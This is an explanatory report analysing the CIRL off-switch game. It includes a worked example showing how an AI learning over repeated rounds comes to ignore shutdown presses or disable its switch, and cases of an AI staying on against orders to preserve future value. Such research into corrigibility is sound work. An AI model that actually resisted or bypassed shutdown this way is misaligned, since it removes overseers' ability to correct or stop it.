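# Why an AI that learns human values over repeated games may stop responding to its shutdown button

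## The off-switch game and what a button press tells the AI

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of an AI that works for a human and has to learn what the human wants from the human's behavior. Four researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed it in 2016 and soon applied it to an old worry that a capable AI might stop people from switching it off. They concluded that an AI that is unsure what the human wants has a reason to leave its shutdown button alone, because a press gives it information about what the human wants. This conclusion covers a single encounter, and a commenter on an online forum suggested the same year that over many encounters the AI may become so sure of the human's wishes that a press no longer changes its mind. Whether the commenter was right depends largely on how the single encounter works.

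### Shutdown and corrigibility

An AI can resist shutdown without having a survival instinct. The standard agent in AI theory picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of how good the possible outcomes are, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is. An agent is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it keeps running, so almost any goal gives it a reason to stop people from pressing the button.

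Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, named the disposition they would like to see instead. A corrigible agent at least tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive them, it repairs broken safety measures or reports the damage, and it preserves their ability to correct it even when it builds new systems. They also listed formal requirements for a shutdown button, but knew of no design that met them all. *Corrigibility Transformation*, a more recent paper, uses a narrower definition, under which a goal is corrigible if it allows changes that people request through designated channels. In what follows, an AI is corrigible if it accepts correction or shutdown by the people responsible for it, without trying to prevent the shutdown or bring it about. An AI defers if it leaves the human able to stop it and stops when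 told.

Soares and colleagues argue that making an AI uncertain about its own goal may not make it accept shutdown. If programmers told an AI to maximise people's internal satisfaction and left it to learn what satisfies them, it would be uncertain about the details of that goal but not about the goal itself, which is where the programmers made their mistake. The AI would try to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off for drugging people.

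### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning is a technique for watching someone behave and working out which reward function (a rule that scores each situation and action) the behaviour serves. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two flaws in using it to give an AI its goals. An AI that watches a person make coffee could end up wanting coffee itself, and a person who goes about their morning as if nobody were watching is a poor teacher. The paper keeps the AI uncertain about the reward function but makes its goal to maximise the person's reward.

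Their remedy is a game in which two players, a human and an AI, receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter, θ, which stands for what the human cares about. At the start, θ is drawn at random from a probability distribution that both players know, but only the human sees its value. The two then act step by step, each seeing what the other does, and the AI can improve its guess about θ from the human's actions. Researchers also call such games assistance games. The formal definition assumes that θ is static, meaning that it does not change during the game, and this assumption will matter a great deal later.

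The AI's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before seeing some piece of evidence, and its posterior is the set it holds afterwards. It is often easier to work with odds, here the probability that continuing is good for the human divided by the probability that it is bad. If the AI is 90% sure that continuing is good, the odds are 9. Evidence multiplies the odds by how probable that evidence is if continuing is good, divided by how probable it is if continuing is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the two players can do as well as possible even if the AI acts only on the current state of the world and its present belief about θ, without otherwise using the history of the game.

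CIRL games are hard to solve at any realistic size, and for years researchers used them mainly for analysis. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero as the first scalable approach, applied to a Minecraft building task with more than 10^400 possible goals.

### Three moves

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the shutdown problem to a very small CIRL game. The AI is considering an action worth U to the human, where U may be positive or negative, and having the AI off is worth zero. The human knows U, but the AI has only a belief about it.

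The AI moves first. It can act at once, bypassing the human, and disabling the switch is one way to do that. It can announce the action and wait, in which case the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Or it can switch itself off. Since the players share a utility function, one number per outcome is enough:

| AI's move | Human would switch it off | Human would let it proceed |
|---|---|---|
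| Act at once | U | U |
| Wait | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The game lets the AI choose whether the human can use the switch. Dylan Hadfield-Menell explained in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP that the game was meant to study the incentive to bypass oversight, so it had to include an option without oversight.

Write π(U) for the chance that the human lets the action proceed when it is worth U, and E[...] for an average over the AI's belief. The incentive to wait is then

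Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max(E[U], 0).

The first term is the value of waiting, since the AI gets U when the human lets it proceed and zero when the human presses the button. The second is the value of the best the AI can do without asking, which is to act if the action looks good on average and switch itself off otherwise. The AI waits if Δ is positive but not if it is negative.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example from *Human Compatible* (2019), a book by Russell, one of the four researchers. An AI assistant is considering whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as it knows, the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to Alice, all equally likely. Booking at once is worth the average of that range, 10, and switching off is worth 0. If the assistant waits and asks Alice first, there is a 60% chance that Alice agrees, in which case the booking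 is worth 30 on average, and a 40% chance that Alice turns it down, which is worth 0. So waiting is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, and Δ is 18 − 10 = 8. This gain comes from the 40% of cases where Alice dislikes the hotel. A booking would be worth −20 on average in those cases, so avoiding it adds 0.4 × 20 = 8.

### Why a rational human is always worth asking

The hotel numbers are not special. Suppose the human is rational, meaning that they let the action proceed when U is zero or more and press the button when U is negative. Waiting then yields U when U is positive and zero when it is not. Mathematicians write this as max(U, 0). Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U, and it is at least as large as 0. Its average must therefore be at least E[U] and at least 0, and so

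Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0) ≥ 0.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in their first theorem that, with a rational human, waiting is never worse than acting or switching off. If the AI gives some probability to both positive and negative values of U, waiting is strictly better than either. It beats acting by the average loss that the human prevents, and it beats switching off by the average gain that the human permits.

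The theorem holds even when the AI is very confident that its action is good, but the advantage of asking over acting shrinks. In a variant that Neth gives, the booking is worth anything between −10 and 90, so the assistant is 90% sure Alice will like it. Booking outright is now worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so the assistant still asks, but gains only half a unit by doing so.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the result to a theorem about the value of information. In I. J. Good's 1967 version, an agent that can learn something for free before choosing should never expect to do worse by learning it. The agent can always ignore what it learns and choose as it would have anyway, and sometimes the new fact will point to a better option. In the off-switch game, the AI can learn whether U is positive or negative, because a rational human's response reveals it.

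The AI's reason to wait depends on the link between the press and U. If lightning decided whether the AI was switched off, and spared it with a fixed probability p, waiting would be worth p·E[U], which can never exceed the larger of E[U] and 0. An AI that sees its overseer's decision as equally unrelated to U therefore has no reason to wait. Hadfield-Menell made the same point on the AXRP podcast when comparing the game with the work of Soares and colleagues, whose model contains no human from whom the agent could learn more about utility.

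Good's theorem requires that the agent maximises expected utility, that learning does not itself reduce the agent's utility, and that the agent is certain it will update its probabilities by the standard rule. Neth doubts that real AI systems will meet these conditions, partly because exact updating is computationally intractable. This is a fair objection to any claim of a guarantee, but the problem with repeated games arises even for an AI that updates perfectly.

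### A human who makes mistakes

Real people press buttons by accident, or fail to press them when they should. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Nobody would want the toddler to be able to switch the car off.

Their model of error is the noisily rational human, who usually picks the better option and errs more often when little is at stake:

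π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)).

The number β measures the noise, in the same units as utility. At β = 0 the human is perfectly rational, and as β grows their choice approaches a coin flip. If β is 10, Alice would let through a hotel worth −40 about 2% of the time and a hotel worth −5 about 38% of the time.

This is enough to make the theorem fail. If Alice has a β of 10 in the first hotel example, where the booking is worth between −40 and 60, the value of asking falls from 18 to about 16.5, which is still far more than the 10 from booking outright. With the same β in the second example, where the assistant is already 90% sure, the value of asking falls from 40.5 to about 39.5. That is less than the 40 from booking outright, so the assistant books the room without asking. The two cases differ only in what the assistant believed beforehand.

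The second theorem makes the trade-off exact for an AI whose belief about U is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

Δ = σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·Pr(C).

Here C is a correction, the event that the human overrules the AI's best guess. If μ is positive, the AI's best guess is to act, and a correction is a press. The term |μ|·Pr(C) is the utility the AI would lose to corrections on average if they came at random, like the lightning. The other term is the utility it gains because corrections don't come at random. The slope of π, π′(U), is how quickly the human's willingness to let the action proceed rises as the action gets better. A steep slope means that the human's choices track U closely. The slope matters more when σ² is large, because an AI that is very unsure about U can learn more from a choice that tracks it.

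The proof uses a standard identity for a normally distributed U: E[U·π(U)] = μ·E[π(U)] + σ²·E[π′(U)]. Subtracting max(μ, 0) from both sides and collecting the terms in μ gives the theorem.

With a noisily rational human there is also a direct way to see which term wins. Suppose μ is positive, and compare the possibility that the action is worth +u with the possibility that it is worth −u. Under the AI's belief, +u is the more probable of the two by a factor of e^(2μu/σ²). A press costs u in the first case and saves u in the second, and the human is more likely to press in the second case by a factor of e^(u/β). The presses do more good than harm when e^(u/β) is larger than e^(2μu/σ²). The u cancels, so the same condition holds for every such pair, and the AI waits exactly when

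σ² > 2βμ.

The AI has an incentive to wait for the human only if its uncertainty (σ) is large enough relative to how error-prone the human is (β) multiplied by how good the action looks (μ). With μ = 10 and β = 5, the incentive is zero at σ = 10. It is about 3.3 at σ = 20 and about −1 at σ = 5, and it approaches −1.2 as σ approaches zero.

That last figure matters most, and it follows directly from the definition of Δ without assuming a bell curve. Suppose the AI is certain that the action is worth u. If u is positive, Δ = π(u)·u − u = −u·(1 − π(u)), which is negative unless the human is sure to let the action proceed. If u is negative, Δ = π(u)·u, which is negative unless the human is sure to press the button. A fully certain AI therefore gains nothing by waiting, and it expects to lose something whenever the human can err. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw the same conclusion, although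 their printed formula for this case appears to have its two lines swapped. As printed, it would never make the incentive negative, which contradicts the corollary it is meant to support.

The AI loses little by waiting for a noisily rational human, because such a human rarely errs when the stakes are high. For an action that looks good on average, the expected loss from waiting never exceeds about 0.28β, whatever the AI believes. Even a modest downside to disabling the switch would outweigh that loss. But this result depends on errors becoming rarer as the stakes rise. Neth considers an Alice who gives the wrong answer with the same probability whatever the stakes. In the example where the assistant is 90% sure, an error rate of just over 1.2% is enough to make booking without asking the better choice. A more confident assistant would stop asking at an even lower error rate.

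The same example shows where the comparison with Good's theorem fails. If the error rate is 2% and Alice says no, the assistant should conclude that there is about an 84% chance she dislikes the hotel. Yet the booking still has a positive expected value, because Alice would lose only 5 on average if the no was sincere and would gain 45 if it was a slip. An assistant that could hear the answer and then choose freely would book either way, but waiting in the off-switch game means obeying the answer. With a rational human this makes no difference, since the AI would want to do whatever the human chose. When the human can err, obeying the answer may not be worthwhile, even though the information still is.

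None of this depends on bell curves or on one formula for human error. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, calculated the value of waiting for any belief and any error rates. It is the average gain from good actions that the human lets through, minus the average loss from bad actions that the human lets through by mistake. (The statement of their main theorem has the wrong probability in the last term, but the proof has the right one.) They represent an erring human as one who minimises utility, which Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, find unrealistic. Benavoli and colleagues rebuilt the game so that the AI learns the human's utility from the preferences the human expresses, and they reached much the same conclusion. The AI always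 stays under supervision if the human is rational, but if the human's rationality is limited, it does so only if it keeps track of its own uncertainty, and even that may not be enough.

### What the one-round game leaves out

A designer could try to keep the AI deferential by making it more uncertain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied how this would affect the AI's usefulness. They modelled a population of customers with different utilities and gave the AI a noisy reading of each customer's utility. The AI was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior. Past a certain point, inflating the uncertainty strengthened the incentive to wait but made the AI less useful, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from. In a well-built AI, the evidence therefore determines the σ in the formula, so the designer is not really free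 to choose it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues kept their model of the off-switch game deliberately simple, and they acknowledge two limits. First, the players meet only once. They left sequences of decisions to future work, and nine years later *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) still listed the repeated version as future work. Second, the human's decision about the button is the AI's only source of information about what the human wants. With other sources available, they note, an AI might disable the switch, learn what it needs elsewhere, and only then decide whether to act.

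When the game is repeated, the AI enters each new round with evidence from all the earlier ones, so the current button press is no longer its only evidence. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that in the version of the game with several rounds, the AI's uncertainty about the objective, σ, also falls over time.

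## How repeated play can teach the AI to disregard the button

The worry about repetition comes from a comment under a 2016 post about other ways CIRL can go wrong, on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a discussion site for technical work on AI alignment. The commenter suggested that if the human and the AI play the game repeatedly, the AI may come to think it so unlikely that the human gets anything out of the button that it no longer shuts down. The commenter called this a potential failure that would depend on exactly how the game and the learning are structured, and admitted to an incomplete understanding of CIRL. As a possible remedy, the commenter suggested modeling the human's utility as changing over time, but gave no calculation.

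It also fails to distinguish between two beliefs the AI might form. Before the next round, the AI might conclude that the human has nothing to gain from pressing the button, so it has no reason to keep the button working. Or it might conclude, after a press, that the human has nothing to gain from the shutdown. The second belief seems stranger, because the press is evidence against it. Yet in a simple model, the AI needs exactly as much confidence to ignore a press as to disable the button in advance, though one would expect it to need more.

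### A worked example

This example is the report's own. At the start of each round, the AI announces that it is about to continue with its task. The human presses the button or stays quiet, and the AI then either continues or stays off until the next round. For now the button only sends a message, so the AI can ignore it. Each round in which the AI continues is worth G to the human if continuing is good and −B if it is bad. Staying off is worth 0. The human knows whether continuing is good or bad, and this never changes. The AI starts out considering the two equally likely.

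In 5% of rounds the human slips, either pressing the button when continuing is good or not pressing it when continuing is bad. Call this slip rate ε. A quiet round, in which the human could have pressed but did not, has a probability of 95% if continuing is good and 5% if it is bad, so it multiplies the AI's odds that continuing is good by 95/5 = 19. A press has the opposite probabilities and divides the odds by 19.

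If p is the probability that continuing is good, the AI continues when pG is greater than (1 − p)B, which is the same as

p/(1 − p) > B/G.

In words, the odds must exceed the harm ratio. A press divides the odds by 19, and the AI disregards it if the odds that remain are still above the harm ratio. That happens when the odds before the press exceed

(B/G) × (1 − ε)/ε.

With a slip rate of 5%, this threshold is 19 times the harm ratio. If continuing would do 100 times as much harm in the bad case as good in the good case, the threshold is 1,900. The table shows the AI's first four rounds with a human who has stayed quiet so far.

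| Quiet rounds so far | Odds before the human responds | Odds if the human stays quiet | AI then | Odds if the human presses | AI then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 19 | stays off | 0.05 | stays off |
| 1 | 19 | 361 | continues | 1 | stays off |
| 2 | 361 | 6,859 | continues | 19 | stays off |
| 3 | 6,859 | 130,321 | continues | 361 | continues |

After two quiet rounds, the AI still shuts down when the button is pressed, because the press leaves a 5% chance that continuing is bad, and at these stakes continuing would be worth about −4G on average. After three quiet rounds, a press leaves less than a 0.3% chance that continuing is bad. Continuing is then worth about 0.7G on average, so the AI carries on.

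The human's answer changes what the AI does in only two of the four rounds. In the first round the AI is so cautious that it stays off even with permission, and by the fourth it continues even against a press. A higher harm ratio delays this but doesn't increase the number of rounds in which the answer matters. At a ratio of a million, the threshold is 19 million, the AI disregards a press after six quiet rounds, and the answer matters only in the fifth and sixth rounds. The AI's confidence grows exponentially with the number of quiet rounds while the harm ratio stays fixed, so making the possible harm ten thousand times worse adds only three rounds of obedience. A more suspicious starting point also adds little delay. At a harm ratio of 100, an AI that began with odds of 1 to 1,000 against continuing would disregard a press after five quiet rounds instead of three.

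The human can still make the AI respond again by pressing repeatedly, since each press cancels one quiet round. After ten quiet rounds, the odds are about six trillion. Eight presses in a row reduce them to 361, which is still above 100, so the AI stops only at the ninth press. After a hundred quiet rounds, the human would have to press 99 times.

A press is equally strong evidence in every round, since it always divides the odds by 19. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, writes that an AI that learns values has an incentive to follow a shutdown instruction if the instruction provides information about which actions lead to valuable outcomes. In the example, a press always provides some of this information, but the AI will act on it only if it outweighs everything the AI has learned before. After three quiet rounds, a single press is not strong enough to do that.

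Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, found the same kind of threshold in a game without a button. A human and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes, and two blocks remain. One shape needs both at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. The robot assumes that the human builds as if working alone. A human who wants both blocks at the side will certainly put the next one there, but a human who wants the other shape would do the same half the time, so the move can only double the odds in favour of the side-by-side shape. If the robot starts more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, nothing the human does can stop it from building that shape. The stakes are equal and the human's signal changes the odds by a factor of 2, so the rule from the worked example gives threshold odds of 1 × 2 = 2, or a probability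 of two-thirds.

The human in the block game makes no mistakes, but the move they need would also be sensible for someone with the other goal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac remove the threshold by having the robot expect a human who chooses moves in order to inform it. The robot then takes a block at the side as a clear sign that the human wants the side-by-side shape, whatever it believed before. The human in the worked example teaches the AI much less effectively, because they press the button or stay quiet at the same rates in every round, regardless of what the AI has already concluded.

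### Disabling a button and ignoring a message

If the human can pull the plug, the AI gets no chance to weigh the press afterwards. It has to decide before the human responds whether to disable the switch. Let O be the odds at that moment. If the AI leaves the switch alone and continues unless the human presses, the round is worth on average

(O(1 − ε)G − εB) / (O + 1).

The human lets a good continuation go ahead unless they slip, and a bad one only if they slip. If the AI disables the switch and continues regardless, the round is worth

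(OG − B) / (O + 1).

Subtracting one from the other shows that disabling is better when OεG > (1 − ε)B. Dividing both sides by εG gives

O > (B/G) × (1 − ε)/ε,

which is the threshold for ignoring a message. At a harm ratio of 100, disabling the switch would cost the AI about 0.21G after two quiet rounds and gain it about 0.04G after three.

The thresholds are the same because disabling the switch matters only if the human presses it. An AI considering whether to disable it must therefore decide what it would want to do if a press came. An AI that has just received a press by message must make the same decision. So the two beliefs in the 2016 comment are either both true or both false, at least for an AI that updates its odds correctly and loses nothing by disabling the switch.

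In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) built a general model of shutdown that separates the human's request, the AI's decision whether to obey, and the shutdown itself. The model covers both buttons that the AI can ignore and buttons that shut it down directly, whatever it decides. They also treat a long interaction as a series of one-step problems. In each problem, everything the AI has done so far counts as its earlier decision. For example, an AI that disables its switch in round four has in this sense already decided how it will respond in round five.

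Over many rounds, ignoring the button still differs in practice from disconnecting it. An AI that ignores presses continues to receive them, and nine in a row can lead it to obey the button again. If it cuts the wire and no longer registers presses, the human can't use the button to change its mind. The AI has some reason to avoid this, because later presses could be useful evidence. It would rather stop the button from shutting it down and keep observing the presses.

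### How much the AI gains

An AI that crosses the threshold may still gain little by disregarding presses. In the worked example, even an AI that is certain that continuing is good gains at most εG per round, or 0.05G, because it avoids only the occasional mistaken shutdown.

With the noisily rational human, the gain has the ceiling of about 0.28β that came up earlier. If the AI has learned that its action is worth exactly u, and u is positive, a mistaken press costs u and has probability 1/(1 + e^(u/β)), so by bypassing the human the AI gains

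u / (1 + e^(u/β)).

The gain is largest at u ≈ 1.28β, where the human wrongly presses the button about 22% of the time. (If x = u/β, the derivative is zero when (x − 1)e^x = 1, so x ≈ 1.278, and the maximum gain in units of β is x − 1.) For an action worth 10β, the gain is below 0.0005β, which looks reassuring.

The reassurance depends on the game lasting one round. If a press switches the AI off for good, a human who presses by mistake also loses everything the AI would have done in later rounds. With 100 rounds left, each worth u, the loss is 100u instead of u. If the human's chance of pressing by mistake depends only on the current round, the ceiling for a single press rises a hundredfold, to about 28β.

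Suppose an AI is certain that continuing is good, and in each round there is a 5% chance that the human presses the button by mistake. If the human could restart the AI after each mistake, an AI that obeyed every press would lose an average of 5 rounds' worth of utility over 100 rounds. If the first press is final, an obedient AI completes only about 19 of the 100 rounds on average and loses the utility of the other 81.

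A human who understood this might take more care. If they weighed all the remaining rounds together before pressing, and their errors followed the same formula with 100u in place of u, the ceiling would return to 0.28β. Freedman and Gleave (2022) argue in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* that human error instead grows with the length of the plan, because people find a long plan harder to judge than a single action, and that this makes the AI more willing to disregard shutdown commands. They give the example of a human who mistakenly tells the AI to shut off 10% of the time. The mathematics of the game can't show which view is closer to the truth, because that depends on how people behave.

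Later rounds also affect the threshold, because an AI that can change its mind later has a further reason to keep going. If it had to choose once and for all between stopping and continuing to the end, the number of rounds would multiply gains and losses alike, and the threshold would stay the same. In the worked example, after two quiet rounds and a press, the odds are 19 and continuing loses about 4G on average in the current round. If obeying means shutting down for good and ten more rounds would otherwise follow, the AI can ignore this press and then stop or continue according to the human's next response. Each of the ten rounds then adds about 0.65G on average. The total of 6.5G exceeds the 4G loss, so the AI now disregards a press one round earlier than before.

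The AI would do better still to sit out the current round without shutting down. Freedman and Gleave give an example with 100 rounds, in which the AI can take an action worth −1 or another worth +1 but doesn't know which is which. It proposes the bad one, and the human tells it to shut off. The AI would obey in a one-round game, but here it has 99 rounds left and another action to try, so it stays on, does nothing for a round, and then proposes the other action. The human never makes a mistake and the AI is still uncertain, so it disobeys because of the value of future rounds, not because of the growing confidence that worried the commenter. Freedman and Gleave also found that letting the human answer "wait" as well as "shut off" fixes this case. A human who sees a better option ahead can then say so, and the AI has no incentive to stay on when told to shut off.

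*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies what happens when the human and the AI see different things. It models only a single round, but describes the sequential case as particularly interesting to explore because of incentives like these.

### What the effect depends on

The worked example assumes that continuing is either good in every round or bad in every round, so evidence accumulates across rounds. Suppose instead that a fair coin toss before each round decides whether continuing will be good or bad in that round. What the human did in earlier rounds is then irrelevant to the current one. The odds return to 1 at the start of every round and a press lowers them to 1/19, so the AI never disregards a press if the harm ratio is above 1/19.

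Fresh draws stop the odds from growing, but the coin must also be reasonably fair, or the odds will be high from the start. If continuing is good in 9,999 rounds out of 10,000 and the AI knows this, it starts every round with odds of 9,999 to 1. A press lowers them to about 526 to 1, and at a harm ratio of 100 the AI ignores the press even in the first round.

CIRL, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined it, fits the worked example because its reward parameters are static. But static parameters do not make every action equally good. A person with fixed tastes may welcome one hotel booking and hate the next, and an assistant that has learned a lot about their taste in hotels may know nothing about what they want from a doctor. Evidence from past rounds is useful only to the extent that the new decision resembles the old ones. The AI would therefore probably be most likely to disregard the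 button in routine work and least likely to do so when trying something new.

The example also assumes that the human's slips are independent, so failing to press in one round doesn't make a failure in the next more likely. Without this assumption, ten quiet rounds may provide little more evidence than one. For example, the AI might think there is a 1% chance that the human wasn't watching in any earlier round and has only now started. In that case, the human would have been silent earlier whether continuing was good or bad, so the present press is the only real evidence. Allowing for this 1% chance keeps the odds that continuing is good from exceeding about 5.3 after a press, however many quiet rounds came before. At a harm ratio of 100, the AI would therefore always obey, and it would do so even if the chance were only 0.06%.

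Doubt about whether the human is watching keeps the AI from disregarding the button only if the AI thinks the human may have just begun to watch. If it suspects only that the human never watches, a press proves that somebody is watching. The AI then concludes that the human was also watching in earlier rounds and chose not to press, so it counts those silences in full as evidence.

Finally, the AI has to treat silence as evidence, and how much silence should count depends on how well the human can detect a problem. In the example, the human presses 95% of the time when they see harm. Many real overseers would miss most problems and seldom press without a reason. Suppose the human presses in 10% of rounds when continuing is bad and in 0.1% when it is good. A quiet round then multiplies the odds that continuing is good by only 0.999/0.9 = 1.11, while a press divides them by 100. At a harm ratio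 of 100, the AI first disregards a press after 89 quiet rounds, compared with three in the original example. An AI that ignored silence would never become more confident through quiet rounds, but it would violate the rules of probability if the human really was able to press.

These calculations don't show whether the AI's confidence is justified. An AI that also learned about the human's wishes from other behaviour could reach the threshold without any quiet rounds.

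### A human who never slips

It would be natural to think that an AI is slower to disregard a more reliable human. In the worked example it is usually quicker. After n quiet rounds the odds are ((1 − ε)/ε)^n, and one press takes away one of those factors, so the AI disregards the press when

((1 − ε)/ε)^(n − 1) > B/G.

| Slip rate | Effect of a quiet round on the odds | Quiet rounds before the AI disregards a press, harm ratio 100 | Same, harm ratio 1,000,000 | Most the AI can gain per round |
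|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | × 1.5 | 13 | 36 | 0.4G |
| 20% | × 4 | 5 | 11 | 0.2G |
| 5% | × 19 | 3 | 6 | 0.05G |
| 0.1% | × 999 | 2 | 4 | 0.001G |

A press from a reliable human is strong evidence, but so was each earlier round in which that human didn't press the button, and there were more of those. Greater reliability does shrink the AI's reward for disobeying. With a slip rate of 0.1%, disobeying avoids one mistaken shutdown in a thousand rounds, and a very small penalty for tampering with the switch would outweigh that benefit.

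If the slip rate is exactly zero, a single quiet round makes the AI certain that continuing is good, because this human would have pressed if it were bad. The AI then expects no more presses, so it is indifferent between leaving the switch alone and disabling it. Freedman and Gleave reach the same conclusion for an AI that knows the value of its action. The indifference also fits the first theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which the AI strictly prefers to wait for a rational human only while it thinks the action could be either good or bad. In the worked example, that strict preference lasts until the first quiet round. After that, even a slight inconvenience in waiting for the human would make the AI stop waiting.

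If the human did press the button, the AI would have no rule for what to believe. A press is impossible if continuing is good, and the earlier silence is impossible if continuing is bad, so the formula for the new odds divides zero by zero. Carey and Everitt distinguish two senses of obedience. An AI is fully obedient if it would shut down whenever a request came, including one that somebody forced from outside the normal run of events. It is obedient in a weaker sense if it always shuts down after a request that has some chance of occurring. An AI that is rightly certain a flawless human wants it to continue passes the weaker test automatically, even if it has disconnected the button, because no request will ever come.

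## What repeated-game proofs and simulations have found

The worked example has only two possible utility functions and one button, so its result may not hold in larger games. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a more general case, in which a robot takes orders of any kind over many rounds from a human who sometimes makes mistakes. The paper proves that as the robot learns what the human wants, it comes to follow an order only when it would have done the same thing anyway.

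### Orders instead of a button

In each round, the human orders the robot to take one of several actions, and the robot either obeys or takes a different one. Every action has a list of features, such as the speed and comfort of a car journey, and its reward is a weighted sum of them. The weights make up θ, which only the human knows. The human is noisily rational and orders an action with reward r with probability proportional to e^(r/β). The robot receives the order before it acts, as in the version of the worked example where the button only sends a message.

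In this game, nothing the robot does in one round affects its choices in the next, and the human can't switch it off permanently. The robot therefore doesn't need to protect its future, so its only reason to disobey an order is that it expects another action to be better.

Milli and colleagues track a robot's obedience and its autonomy advantage. Obedience is the probability that the robot follows the order in a given round. Autonomy advantage is the average reward from the robot's chosen actions minus the average reward from the actions the human ordered. A robot that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of zero, so a robot must sometimes disobey to earn more reward on average than it would by following orders.

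Their first theorem is that the best possible robot averages the reward weights under its posterior and picks the action that scores highest with those averages. This works because the reward is a weighted sum, so an action's expected reward depends only on the average weights. The robot's autonomy advantage is never negative in any round, because it could always have obeyed, which is the same reasoning as in Good's argument about free information.

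By the third theorem, this robot obeys every order if and only if the human is rational. If the human never errs, the robot can rule out any weights under which some order so far, including the present one, was not the best choice. All the remaining weights favor the present order, and so does their average. Repetition therefore doesn't make the robot disobey a rational human, at least while its model of that human is correct.

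The second theorem covers humans who make mistakes. If the robot's estimate of the weights converges to the truth, its autonomy advantage converges to the largest possible value, which is the average reward of the best action minus the average reward of the human's orders. Its obedience converges to the probability that the human's order is the best action. In the two-state example, if continuing is good and the human gives the wrong order 5% of the time, obedience would settle at 95% and the autonomy advantage at 0.05G per round. By then the orders no longer influence the robot, which does what the human says only when the order matches the action it would have chosen anyway.

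The printed proof has a small flaw. It assumes that the probability of the estimate exactly equaling the true weights approaches 1, but an average over a continuous range of weights will almost never be exactly right. The conclusion still holds, because an estimate close to the true weights leads to the same action unless two actions are nearly tied, in which case the choice hardly matters.

The theorem applies to any estimation method that converges on the truth, not only to ideal Bayesian estimation. A designer can't avoid the effect by choosing a learning algorithm that needs less compute, unless that algorithm never learns what the human wants.

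### What the simulations add

Milli and colleagues simulated how quickly this happens for a robot with 10 actions and 10 features per round. They drew the weights and the features from standard normal distributions and set β to 2. The robot used the maximum-likelihood estimate, the weights that made the orders so far most probable, without any prior. As it learned, its obedience fell and its autonomy advantage rose towards the maximum. With a less rational human, the advantage ended up higher but took longer to get there, because the human's orders left more room for improvement and revealed less about the weights. The worked example shows the same pattern.

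With these settings, the human is rather unreliable. By a rough calculation, the human orders the best of the ten actions a little under half the time, so the robot eventually disobeys more than half its orders. In most of these cases the robot picks a better action than the one the human named, which is very different from resisting shutdown.

The simulation has no off switch, but suppose we add one as an eleventh option, doing nothing for the round, which is worth zero. This is the best option only if the other ten actions are all worth less than zero, which happens in one round out of 1,024. A human with a β of 2 would order it in about one round in twenty, almost always by mistake. A robot that had learned the weights would therefore correctly ignore more than 99% of the orders to do nothing.

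That number depends heavily on the set-up, in which good and bad actions are equally common and equally extreme. There is nearly always something worth doing, and no action is a hundred times as bad as the others are good. Real shutdown orders, though, often come from people who have noticed a serious problem. The calculation still shows that the second theorem offers no special protection for orders to stop. The robot follows them, like any other order, when it independently agrees.

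### Wrong features and early obedience

The theorems assume that the robot knows which features matter to the human. Milli and colleagues also simulated robots whose models included too few or too many features.

A robot with missing features obeyed less than it should have, and its autonomy advantage could be negative, meaning the human would have been better off with a robot that always obeyed. This is probably because the robot can't explain some orders with the features it has, so it attributes them to human error. For example, if a car has no feature for motion sickness, an order to take a slower road looks like a mistake. More data does not correct this, because the robot has no weight to adjust for the missing feature.

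A robot whose model had irrelevant extra features obeyed more than it would have with the correct model, and still eventually reached the maximum advantage, because it only had to learn that the extra weights are zero. The researchers conclude that designers should err on the side of too many features. This is sensible advice for safety during learning, but the extra features only delay the loss of obedience. Once the robot has learned that they don't matter, it is in the same position as a robot that never had them.

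How the robot estimates the weights also affects whether it obeys the human's first order. If the designer caps the size of the weights at a large enough number, the maximum-likelihood robot obeys the first order whenever some set of weights would make it the best choice, so it obeys whenever any other robot that acts on an estimate of the weights would. The ideal Bayesian robot may not, because a strong prior can outweigh a single order. A wrong value of β also doesn't change the maximum-likelihood robot's actions. Its estimate depends only on the ratio of the weights to β, so a wrong β multiplies every estimated weight by the same factor and leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged.

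Even so, some orders can look senseless to the robot. Milli and colleagues give an example with three actions, each described by two features, with values (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Whatever the weights are, the middle action is never strictly the best, since one of the other two is at least as good. If the middle action were switching off, a robot of this kind would never have a positive reason to follow an order to do it.

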